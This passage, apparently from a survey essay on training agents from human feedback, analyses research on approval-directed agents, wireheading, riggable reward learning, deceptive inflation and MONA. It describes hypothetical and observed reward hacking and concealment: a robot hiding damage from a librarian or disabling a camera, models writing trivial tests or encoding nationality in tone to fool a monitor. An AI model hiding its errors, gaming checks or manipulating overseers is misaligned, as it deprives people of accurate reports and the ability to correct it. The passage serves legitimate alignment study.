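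The researchers tested COACH on the wheeled robot, which made a decision every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including following a ball and going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. With TAMER, it learned only three of the five and tended to forget earlier lessons. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the style of feedback COACH was built for, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods would perform with an untrained person giving feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the approach to deep neural networks.

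Shah and colleagues point out that an agent can't know in advance whether a new trainer will respond to immediate results, to whether each action was right, or to improvement. They show that the original COACH can settle on poor behaviour because it leaves out the discount factor. In their example, one route gives a reward of 10 at once and the other gives 4 and then 10. The longer route is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH would choose it anyway. They multiply the update by γ for each step that has passed, and prove that the new version converges under all three kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum. Their proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that correct behaviour continues to receive a 1 at every step. In the corridor, the points stop when the robot arrives, so an agent that adds them up would again do better by pacing.

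### Choosing the better of two

A person can compare two actions and choose the better one, instead of scoring one action at a time. They judge each action against the other, so their judgement depends less on how the agent behaved earlier. Paul Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the one they preferred, and the researchers fitted a reward model to their choices.

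Fitting the model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores the model gives to the two options:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The score for a clip of several steps is the sum of the predicted rewards for each step.

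Take the corridor again. If the model scores a step forward at +1 and a step back at −0.5, the probability that the teacher prefers the step forward is:

1 / (1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 82%

Scores of +0.5 and −1 give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference, which is 1.5 in both cases. But an agent that adds up rewards will behave differently, because it gains half a point from each loop with the earlier pair and loses half a point with this one. The developers can't find out which pair is right by comparing single steps, but they could by comparing whole attempts of different lengths, such as 20 steps of pacing and three steps to the shelf, because a constant added to every step changes the longer attempt's total more.

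Comparisons also don't show whether either option was acceptable. A wheelchair user can prefer being grazed to being rammed without approving of either. To train an agent to recognise disapproval, developers also need some judgements of single actions, or a comparison with doing nothing.

Once the reward model is ready, the agent trains to maximise the model's scores. The model thus turns the person's judgement about which behaviour is better into reward for the agent to accumulate. A later section describes what happens when an agent finds behaviour that the model wrongly scores highly.

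### Learning from ordinary conversations

Comparisons usually come from paid annotators looking at isolated examples. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) made them from ordinary conversations instead. GPT-4o sorted the user messages in WildChat and classed 26.5 per cent as new attempts at an earlier request that included feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail. Only 1.25 per cent were praise. After the fifth exchange in a conversation, feedback made up 83 per cent of what users wrote, presumably because satisfied users stop earlier.

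When a user complained about an answer, the researchers had a language model revise it to address the complaint. They treated the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. For each request that drew no complaint, the model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The reward model took into account a *persona*, a short summary of what that user had seemed to want in earlier conversations. If a user often asked for statistics, answers that contained them would score higher.

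They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which doesn't need a separate reward model at the training step. The method uses the Bradley–Terry formula but derives each score from the model's own probabilities:

score of an answer = β × log(its probability under the model in training ÷ its probability under the original model)

The setting β controls how sharply the method separates the two answers. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, and β is 1, the formula gives an 80 per cent chance that the user prefers the preferred answer over the rejected one. Further training raises that figure. Jin and colleagues also give the model the persona, so it can learn to answer different people differently.

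They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and had a stronger model judge its answers against ChatGPT's original ones by predicting how that particular user would rate them. The untrained model won 32.5 per cent of the time. Training on revisions guided by complaints raised this to 52.0 per cent, while training on answers rewritten from scratch, without using the complaints, raised it to 46.3 per cent. About 14 of the 19.5 points of improvement therefore came from training on better answers of any kind, and the complaints account for the other six or so. On a standard benchmark of single requests with no user history, the two trained models scored almost the same, 35.2 per cent with complaints and 34.7 per cent without. In a small human study, ten people preferred the complaint-trained model to the untrained one 72.6 per cent of the time, but they didn't compare it with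 the model trained on answers rewritten from scratch.

Another weakness of the data is that users' complaints may not apply to the answers they are paired with. The users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers, but the researchers discarded those to avoid training on ChatGPT's output and had Llama write new ones to fit the conversations.

Training also depended heavily on filtering. One check discarded any revision that a reward model scored below the original, and another removed low-quality examples. Without the filtering, the improvement in users' imagined ratings shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Some filtering is necessary, since users sometimes complain about a justified refusal. But because of the first check, a user's disapproval shaped the model mainly when the reward model scored the revision at least as high as the original. The check may therefore have removed some of the most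 useful complaints, those about faults that the reward model couldn't detect.

Jin and colleagues also report gains in mathematics and science. They took 10,000 wrong mathematics solutions and simulated a user who said which step looked wrong without giving the answer. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. They don't report a version trained on solutions rewritten without the hint, so it's unclear how much the simulated user contributed. Together with the gains that Kleine Buening and colleagues reported in 2026, the results suggest that a model can learn from what users write in passing. However, these results came from stored conversations, whereas an agent that learns continuously from its own users would also change what those users say next.

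### Working out what the person objected to

A user can write that an answer left out statistics, but a frown doesn't identify the fault, and the agent may have done several things in the previous few seconds. Working out which of them caused the reaction is the *credit assignment* problem. Ho and colleagues mention pigeons that developed "superstitious" habits in conditioning experiments because food happened to arrive after some irrelevant movement. Similarly, a library robot could learn to avoid the atlas shelf because a reader once scowled at it there.

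Timing is part of the difficulty, because people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react and the wheeled robot made between six and 24 decisions in that time. TAMER can handle the delay by dividing the feedback among recent actions. COACH shifts the feedback back by a fixed interval, which MacGlashan and colleagues set at six decisions. It then spreads the feedback over earlier actions with an *eligibility trace*, a running record in which each past action's weight is multiplied by λ at every step. With λ at 0.95, an action keeps about 21 per cent of its weight after a second. For the strongest reward they set λ at 0.9999, so an action kept about 83 per cent of its weight after a minute. This let the trainer reward a whole sequence at once, such as turning to face the cylinder, approaching it and stopping.

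Long traces can bring back the reward cycle. In the corridor, a step back earns −0.5, but with λ at 0.95 it also gets 0.95 of the +1 for the next step forward, so stepping back is rewarded overall. The problem goes away if the teacher's praise fades as the robot improves, as COACH assumes. But the participants who kept rewarding a backtracking dog show that people can't always be relied on to reduce their praise.

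The same question arises in long conversations, where a satisfied user may have been pleased by the third answer or the ninth. *UserRL* (2025) compared ways of distributing credit across turns when training agents for such conversations, mostly with language models playing the users. Scoring the whole conversation worked better than giving each turn a finely graded share of the credit. Finer credit helps only if developers know which turns deserve it, and guessing wrong may be worse than scoring the conversation as a whole.

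A single action can also have several effects at once, and then the timing of the feedback doesn't show which effect prompted it. In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) built an agent that has to work out which of two side effects bothers a user. Its main task is to collect rubbish in a simulated living room and return home. On the way it may leave a table out of place or run over a cat's tail, and the researchers laid out two rooms so that it can't avoid both and still do its job. A simulated user minds about the table, the cat, both or neither, and the agent doesn't know which.

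The agent works in a three-stage cycle called Act-Assess-Apologise. After each action, it checks whether the user has become upset. If so, it looks for harms that have just occurred, such as a table that is no longer in place, and treats itself as responsible for a harm that appeared when the user's mood changed. It then uses a template to apologise, naming the harm and promising to avoid it, and gives that harm a higher priority. This requires no new training, because the agent has already learned how different routes affect the table, the cat and the rubbish, and only their order of priority changes.

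How well the agent assigned blame depended on the room and the user. In the first room, when the user cared only about the table, between 90 and 95 per cent of its apologies were accurate, depending on its initial priorities. When the user cared only about the cat, accuracy was between 8 and 29 per cent in the settings where it apologised at all. Harland and colleagues suspect that the table and the cat were too close together in that room. In the second room, where they were further apart, accuracy for the cat-loving user was at least 94 per cent. (The paper's overall averages are harder to compare, because some of them count settings without any apologies as zero and one leaves such settings out.)

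The agent achieved these results under favourable conditions. It could see the user's mood perfectly, and only its own behaviour ever upset the user. It also had a complete list of possible offences. If a real person had objected to the noise of its wheels, the agent could only have attributed the objection to the table or the cat, or failed to apologise.

Assigning blame correctly didn't always improve the agent's behaviour either. In the second room, with the user who minded about both harms, the agent apologised in all 800 episodes, with 99 per cent accuracy. But it protected the table and ran over the cat each time, because it hadn't learned a route that spared both. For a user who cared only about the cat, it usually changed course and moved the table instead. In the first room, it often protected the table by giving up on the rubbish.

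The agent could assign blame better by also noticing when a harm *doesn't* upset the user, an improvement that Harland and colleagues propose but didn't test. Suppose the robot moves the table and treads on the cat in the same moment, the user frowns, and each explanation is equally likely. The next day the robot moves only the table, and the user watches without reacting. If a user who minded about the table would frown four times in five, the probability that the table was the problem falls to:

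(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

The cat is now 83 per cent likely to be the cause. This inference works only if the user saw the table move and would have shown any annoyance about it, so the robot has to know when silence counts as evidence. It could also test the other explanation by treading on the cat without moving the table, but asking the user would be kinder and quicker.

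## Choosing which kind of disapproval the agent minimises

Janhonen would have an agent minimise "detected or expected disapproval", but these are different objectives and neither guarantees honesty. Harland and colleagues' agent apologised only when its user became upset, so it had no reason to mention harm nobody had noticed. Suppose the library robot tears a map in a valuable atlas while the reading room is empty. Whether it tells the librarian depends on which kind of disapproval its developers trained it to minimise.

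### A torn map

If the robot reports the tear, the librarian is certain to disapprove, with a disapproval of 2. If the robot puts the atlas back and says nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody finds out, and then the disapproval is 10.

A robot that minimises detected disapproval judges its actions by the reactions it has observed. If it hides ten such tears, there is a 35 per cent chance that nobody finds any of them, and its record then shows an average disapproval of 2 for reporting and none for hiding. A longer record would bring the average for hiding closer to 1, which is still less than 2. Since only the disapproval it detects counts, the robot could do just as well by turning its camera away from the librarian's face.

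A robot that minimises expected future disapproval doesn't need the record. It multiplies 10 by the 10 per cent chance of discovery, gets 1, and hides the tear. It will hide a mistake like this one whenever

chance of discovery × 10 < 2

or in other words whenever discovery is less likely than 20 per cent. The librarian could react more harshly to concealment, but if the chance of discovery were 1 per cent, her disapproval would have to exceed 200 to change the robot's choice. Being kinder about confessions is easier. If she limits her disapproval to 0.5 when the robot owns up, reporting is the better choice at any chance of discovery above 5 per cent. Neither change is much use against a robot that keeps getting better at hiding things, because its skill determines the chance of discovery.

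A robot that acts on considered approval compares plans by how an overseer would rate them now, before it carries one out. A librarian who knew about the tear would rate her disapproval at the full 10 for the plan to hide it and 2 for the plan to report it, so the robot reports it. The chance of discovery doesn't affect her ratings because she is judging the plan itself. But a librarian who didn't know about the tear would see only a plan to put an atlas back on its shelf. She wouldn't object, so the robot would hide the tear.

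### Staying away from people

As Janhonen acknowledges, an agent could also limit disapproval by avoiding people. Suppose nine in ten readers thank the robot for its help and one in ten frowns. Helping 20 readers would bring two frowns on average, while spending the afternoon in the basement would bring none, so a robot that minimises detected or expected disapproval would choose the basement.

Developers can count thanks as well as frowns. If the two have equal weight, the afternoon's work scores 16, so the robot stays in the reading room. But it still scores higher by avoiding any reader who is more likely to frown than to thank it, and those may be the readers it serves worst, such as people whose accents it can't understand.

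An overseer who rates actions can also object to inaction. She would give an afternoon in the basement a low rating even though no reader would have complained about it, so considered approval handles this case well.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, proposed building agents around an overseer's considered approval. The agent, Arthur, predicts how highly the overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after long thought, and picks the one with the highest predicted rating. If Arthur could answer questions in ordinary language, the developers would ask him what rating from 0 to 1 Hugh would give an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The condition that Hugh understands the situation matters a lot. Only the librarian who knows about the torn map meets it.

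Hugh doesn't have to rate most actions himself, because Arthur predicts his ratings. One person can therefore oversee many agents. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate an action after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers, even when a real person would have only seconds to decide. But Arthur never does better than Hugh can appreciate. At chess he plays the moves Hugh considers good, which may not be the best ones, so his play is limited by whichever of them is weaker. Christiano expects that limit to rise, since Arthur can advise Hugh and help design a better overseer for the next agent.

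He argues that this is safer than giving an agent a goal to pursue. Hugh has to judge only the next action, whereas someone who sets a very powerful agent's goal has to judge entire futures. The developers also commit themselves to less, because an agent with the wrong goal might never correct it, while Arthur will change how he reasons, or even who oversees him, if Hugh approves of the change. Mistakes should also do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, he gets a careless agent rather than a hostile one, and he soon notices the mistake unless he deliberately approved of actions that concealed it.

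That exception seems too narrow. The uninformed librarian unknowingly approves of concealment because she mistakes it for ordinary reshelving, and nothing about the result will alert her. Approval-directed agents may well fail gracefully when the overseer is lazy, but we have less reason to expect this when she is uninformed.

Even a well-informed overseer has to choose his rating scale carefully. Christiano imagines an agent, Arthur, deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will collapse, and believes his overseer, Hugh, knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh's ratings should instead reflect how bad each mistake would be. If he gives stopping 0.995 when the bridge would have held, its expected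 rating rises to just above 0.995 and Arthur stops. In high-stakes cases Hugh should also sometimes make Arthur consult him in person even when Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur also asks when he only thinks he knows.

Thinking for longer doesn't always improve a rating. A rater who reflected for a very long time might come to care about different things, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. Christiano therefore prefers ratings made after a few hours of thought at a desk under normal conditions, which are also easier for an agent to predict.

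### Searching for the best-rated action

An agent that takes the action with the highest rating may find one that the overseer has overrated. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* discusses this problem for a system that carries out most of its actions without human involvement. An overseer reviews a small fraction of the actions beforehand, and the system chooses every action to maximise the approval it would get if reviewed. Because the review comes first, an action's actual consequences cannot influence its rating. For example, if the agent plans to burn the damaged atlas before the librarian arrives, the overseer rates the plan while the atlas still exists.

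How the plan looks can still influence the rating. The highest-rated action might be one that the overseer misunderstands or that comes with an argument exploiting her weaknesses. In an extreme case, viewing the proposal might compromise her computer and let the system take over the approval signal.

Christiano replies that if an overseer approves actions rather than outcomes, the system has fewer ways to satisfy her without doing what she intended. It can still mislead or attack her, but it can't search all possible futures for one that meets only the letter of her wishes. She can also get help from other AI systems. Equally powerful ones could object to a proposal, or argue for an alternative while she moderates, and slightly weaker ones could look for faults in the approval process before she relies on it. This help seems valuable, though another system can point out a problem only if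 it knows about the problem and has some reason to mention it.

His last reply concerns how the agent thinks. Arthur might pursue goals internally while working out what Hugh would say, and one of them might lead him to look for errors in Hugh's ratings. Christiano suggests that Hugh's approval could govern these internal steps too. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for his own blind spots. The regress has to end in simple routines that nobody approves individually, but those may be too weak to do much harm. Christiano thinks the most important open question about the proposal is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way. He had no credible concrete scenario in which maximising approval went badly wrong, but said he would be more comfortable with systems that didn't apply their ingenuity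 to exploiting their users. Researchers have since observed manipulation in trained language models, as a later section describes.

### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

*Wireheading* means that an agent tampers with its own measure of success. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, separates an easy version of the problem from a hard one.

The easy problem affects agents that predict their future reward and act to increase it. These agents gain by hacking whatever supplies the reward, as the robot does when it turns its camera away from the librarian's face. Developers can remove this incentive by having the agent evaluate plans with its current measure instead of predicting what the measure will read later. If the current measure counts an angry librarian as bad, turning the camera away doesn't help, because she will be just as angry. Demski calls agents designed this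 way observation-utility agents.

The hard problem is that the measure has to refer to what people want, and an agent can change what people want. Suppose the robot's current measure is how content the librarian will be with her atlases. The robot could persuade her that torn maps don't matter. She really would be content, so the plan would score well even if the robot never tampered with a camera or a reward signal.

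An approval-directed agent would judge that plan by what she thinks of it before hearing the robot's arguments, and she would presumably reject it. The agent uses her judgement to choose its actions and doesn't try to make that judgement more favourable. (Pride may work in a similar way in people, as the next section explains.) Demski sees two difficulties: developers have to be able to trust the agent's learned model of the overseer's judgement, and the agent has to compete with systems that plan ahead freely.

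### Agents that influence what they learn

An agent that learns from social feedback acts while it is still finding out what people want, so it can also make its work easier by influencing what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent able to predict its programmer's answer might avoid asking the question, or word it to get the answer it prefers.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise with the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child adopts whatever goal is named by the first parent they ask. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1, so the child would do better to hear "banker".

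The learning process is *riggable* if the child can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks its own goal by picking a parent. To be *unriggable*, the process must give the same result for every policy when one adds up, over all possible histories of actions and observations,

P(history | policy) × the average goal learned from that history

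A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right goal is a fact about the world that the agent's actions can only reveal:

P(goal | history) = sum over possible worlds of P(goal | world) × P(world | history)

This holds if the parents always agree. If each parent independently gives either answer with equal probability, the process is unriggable but the child can still influence it. Choosing one parent over the other doesn't change the odds of hearing "banker", but when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the goal.

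Armstrong and colleagues tested a simple learning agent on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. They gave each step a penalty of 0.1 and treated the mother's answer as correct.

When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned never to ask. Until it asked, its goal was half banker and half doctor, so it went straight to the money and counted a reward of 4.9. That route earned only −0.1 under the doctor goal it would have learned from its mother, while walking to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. The library robot might avoid the librarian for the same reason if it expected her to replace an easy goal with a harder one.

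When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent knew what the mother would say but still walked to her and back before taking the money, because only hearing the answer could settle its goal. The detour left it with a reward of 9.5 instead of 9.9, so it accepted a certain loss of reward to steer its own learning. With independent parents, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but earned 2.45 by the mother's standard.

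Their remedy is to base the goal on what the agent *would* have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy, such as walking straight to the mother. They compare this with telling an agent to pursue the goal somebody would have written down and put in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would have contained. In the experiments, agents with this remedy took the stethoscope when the mother would have said "doctor" and skipped the pointless walk when she would have said "banker".

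For the library robot, the default might be to ask the librarian a standard question at opening time. The developers would then have to define "asking" and "the librarian" in terms the robot could not reinterpret. Armstrong and colleagues leave that problem open. They also warn that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for social feedback, which is attractive partly because people can correct the agent as it learns.

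### A stand-in for the overseer

An approval-directed agent's model of its overseer can be wrong. More examples of bad behaviour would correct some errors, but Demski describes one that they can't. Suppose people teach a system to recognise bridge-building by labelling examples. The system might learn what building a bridge is, or it might learn what people labelled as building a bridge. The labels will always fit the second idea at least as well as the first, because the second idea is defined by the labels.

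The library robot could similarly learn either to handle atlases carefully or to get its handling labelled as careful. If it hides a tear and fools the person labelling the episode, the resulting label fits only the second lesson. Demski suggests that people also classify made-up cases, set in imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything. They might read about a torn map that no character ever finds, and judge whether the robot handled the atlas well. To choose useful cases, though, people need to know which ideas the system is considering, which would require a way to explain its internal models in terms they understand.

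An accurate stand-in still has the overseer's limits. The overseer may see a whole plan and not understand it. Christiano would give her more time and better assistants, or let her judge the plan in much smaller steps. If she still can't follow it, she can reject it, but then she loses the benefit of anything the agent knows that she doesn't.

### What the overseer cannot see

Often the overseer doesn't see the whole plan or all its consequences. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that ChatGPT users rate answers without seeing all the web pages behind them. In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and can send error messages to a place where the user won't see them. When no error appears, she can't tell whether the assistant left her system alone or hid the message from a failed installation. If she takes the lack of an error message as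 a good sign, her ratings train the assistant to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues assume that an evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges by the average value under that belief:

perceived value = sum over possible events of P(event | what she saw) × value of the event

The same calculation works for the torn map. The librarian sees a closed atlas on its shelf and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the robot is hiding damage. Her disapproval is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the robot does better by hiding the tear than by reporting it. Reporting becomes the better choice once she puts that chance above 20 per cent. The threshold is the same as before, but it now applies to how suspicious she is, and the actual chance of discovery doesn't matter.

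More suspicion would therefore make this robot honest about the tear, but it would also penalise robots that had damaged nothing. If the librarian suspects damage a quarter of the time, every undamaged atlas brings disapproval of 2.5. A robot might then photograph each page to reassure her and leave readers waiting. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, which means doing a task less well in order to make a better impression. They call making results look better than they are *deceptive inflation*. They prove that when a given situation always looks the same to the evaluator, a policy that maximises how good things look must either be truly optimal or show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that people choose consistently according to their beliefs, which real people may well fail to do.

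Developers could model what the evaluator saw and what she would have concluded from it, then use her ratings to infer what she values. In some cases this recovers her values up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, and small experiments by Lang and colleagues suggest that it can improve an agent's performance. In other cases, different values would produce the same ratings. If torn and intact atlases look alike when closed, the librarian's ratings show what she thinks of the average closed atlas, not how much she minds a tear. Developers could learn that if the atlases were opened before she rated them, but not from more ratings of closed ones.

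### MONA: short horizons and a far-sighted overseer

The most direct experimental test of these ideas comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, who work at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want, and in particular hacks that take several steps to set up. An ordinary agent learns to maximise

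reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

whereas a MONA agent learns to maximise

reward now + the overseer's approval of the action

where the approval is her estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. She supplies the foresight, and training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps. This resembles TAMER, which also leaves the trainer to take the future into account, but here the purpose is safety.

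For example, the library robot might unscrew an aisle camera on Monday so that it can work fast and carelessly on Tuesday without anybody seeing. Ordinary training credits Monday's action with Tuesday's gains. Under MONA, unscrewing the camera earns only the approval or disapproval the overseer gives it on Monday. She can disapprove without guessing the robot's plan, as long as she sees no good reason to unscrew a camera. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the present approval, for instance by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now.

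The MONA paper tests the method in three settings, two of which use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the problem, and then for code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same right answer, so that trivial code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model received the same feedback at each step and earned less measured reward, but its code did better on the separate tests.

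In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. The model given ordinary training conveyed nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and the same facts more doubtfully for an English applicant. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and swapping nationalities made little difference.

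The remaining setting was a grid called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents with a long planning horizon learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's foresight, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some horizons.

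The protection depends on the overseer judging whether a plan seems good, without waiting to see how it turns out. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's predictions in the loan task with the results that a frozen copy of a decision-making model achieved from each rewritten application. The hacking returned, and the model being trained again put nationality into the tone of its text. The frozen model responded to the tone, and the good result counted as approval. Delegating the prediction can cause similar trouble. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the rewrite without knowing why it would succeed. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final outcome and rewards each step accordingly is using ordinary reinforcement learning.

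MONA would not have made the robot report the torn map. Putting the atlas back takes a single action, and the overseer's approval of it still depends on whether they know about the tear. Farquhar and colleagues say the method can't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattery in a single reply. In the programming task, a model could also hard-code the expected outputs when it writes the code. Developers can divide the work into smaller steps that are easier to judge, but for a very capable agent the steps might have to be very small.

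The method also reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who rated moves in advance would probably have rejected it, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. This loss is easiest to justify when developers don't trust their measure of success, since a strange move that scores well may then be a hack. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. But they warned against training an agent on the verdicts of a weak monitor, which they compared to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The loan task shows this danger, though perhaps less clearly than the comparison implies, because the model still avoided naming the nationality and still encoded it when they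 accidentally reversed the monitor's reward in one experiment.

### A check in 2026

Heath (2026), an independent researcher, re-examined the grid task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original team's released data, neural networks with ordinary training blocked the camera and hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases. Networks trained with MONA never did, and they completed the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath confirmed what the released data contain but didn't repeat the full training of those networks.

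The new part of the work replaces the perfect overseer with a learned one. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The experiment therefore can't show whether a learned overseer would keep the agent from hacking once it became good at the task.

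## Keeping learned values when nobody is watching

The library robot keeps shelving books after closing time, when no readers are there to react and no librarian reviews its plans. It could then stop following what it learned from people's reactions, for two reasons. If it is still learning, it may find that considerate behaviour no longer brings approval, and drop it. It may also have already learned that people react only when they can see it, and so behave considerately only when someone is watching. An agent has internalised a standard only if it keeps to it despite both problems, and a design that addresses one may do nothing about the other.

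### Why learned behaviour fades

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, reproduced the fading in a simple simulation. A learner moves around a five-by-five grid that contains three obstacles and a green square in random positions. It can turn on the spot without penalty, but each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045. Reaching the green square earns no reward in itself, but a simulated caregiver gives the learner a reward of 0.4 each time.

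If the square is four steps away, the trip earns 0.4 − (4 × 0.045) = 0.22 while the caregiver is there. Once the caregiver has gone, the same trip earns −0.18, and turning on the spot earns 0. After the researchers removed the caregiver at 6,000 episodes, a learner using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm soon stopped reaching the square. When the caregiver stayed, the same kind of learner kept improving until its performance was nearly optimal.

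The behaviour faded because the learner kept learning and treated the caregiver's absence as a reward of zero. Developers can avoid either condition. COACH makes no change when its trainer gives no feedback, so the agent can keep a habit after the praise stops. Developers can also stop the training, as they usually do when they release a chatbot with a fixed policy. But an agent that has stopped learning can't adapt to a new building or task, and one that learns only from a trainer has to wait for the trainer to return before it can adapt.

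### An internal model of the caregiver

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner want the learner to carry on learning alone, so they have it produce its own reward. Their *internal social reward model* is a neural network that predicts how much the caregiver would reward a given action in a given situation. The learner stores the rewards it receives while the caregiver is present and trains the network on them. Most actions earn nothing from the caregiver, and a network could be right most of the time by always predicting zero, so the researchers balanced the training examples. The learner's total reward is then

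environmental reward + P × caregiver's reward + (1 − P) × internal reward

where P is 1 if the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. If the network has learned well, it predicts about 0.4 for reaching the green square, and the four-step trip is still worth about 0.22 to a learner on its own. Over ten runs, learners with the internal model went on reaching the square after the caregiver left, at the same rate as learners whose caregiver had stayed.

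A harder test was whether the learner could use its internal model to learn something new. The researchers trained learners with a caregiver in grids that had one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five obstacles and no caregiver. After the move, one version stopped learning, another learned from its internal model, and a third learned from the caregiver's true rewards. The researchers added up the reward a caregiver would have given each version in 100 new episodes. The learner with the internal model did significantly better than the one that had stopped learning. It did not differ significantly from the one with true rewards, but with only ten runs of each version, the test could have missed a modest difference. The internal model gave an advantage on all but one of a few hand-picked layouts, and on that one every version already did about as well as possible.

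The internal model probably carried over well because recognising a step that reaches the green square is simpler than finding a way round unfamiliar obstacles, which the policy has to do. But the extra obstacles changed only the route, and new situations can also change what people would want. A library robot that has learned from frowns to keep quiet should still shout when it sees a fire, and these experiments don't show that an internal model would get this right.

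Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also tested a task in which the learner had to help another player. The second player's goal was to reach the green square, but its way was blocked by a boulder that only the learner could move. The caregiver rewarded the learner when the second player got there. After the caregiver left, learners without an internal model soon stopped helping, while those with one kept helping, even in new grids. The researchers compare this to the warm glow people feel when they are generous, but the simulation shows only that a network can predict a reward that depends on another player.

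They also point out that a real caregiver might more naturally praise the learner as soon as it moved the boulder. Unless the learner could work out what the praise was for, it would conclude that moving boulders was the goal, and its internal model would keep rewarding it for moving them even when nobody needed to get past.

### When the internal model is wrong

An agent that optimises its own predictions will also exploit their errors. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the learner reached the green square less often. It circled in loops for which the model predicted too much reward. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.25 for one step. Each move subtracts 0.045, so a four-square loop that includes that step yields 0.25 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.07 per lap. The robot that paced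 the corridor exploited a teacher's praise in much the same way, but the teacher could see it happening.

More feedback makes such errors rarer. In the simulation, each doubling of the number of rewards cut the model's mean squared error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when

marginal benefit of more feedback < marginal cost of more feedback

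The rule is reasonable but hard to apply, because the benefit depends on situations the learner hasn't met yet. The researchers acknowledge that a learner can estimate this benefit only weakly, and suggest that cultural evolution could estimate it on average. Developers of a new kind of agent have no history of cultural evolution to draw on.

The formula for total reward has another weakness. Reward comes from the caregiver when she is present and from the learner's internal model when she is absent. If the model gives higher rewards than she does, a learner that could send her away would gain by doing so. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the researchers, not the simulated learners, decided when she left. Developers could remove the incentive by always using the internal model for reward and using the caregiver's reactions only to train it, though the agent might still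 try to influence those reactions.

Even a perfect internal model of the caregiver's reactions would preserve her blind spots. If the librarian saw only closed atlases, the model will predict no disapproval for hiding a torn page, and the robot will keep hiding torn pages after she has left.

### An imagined audience

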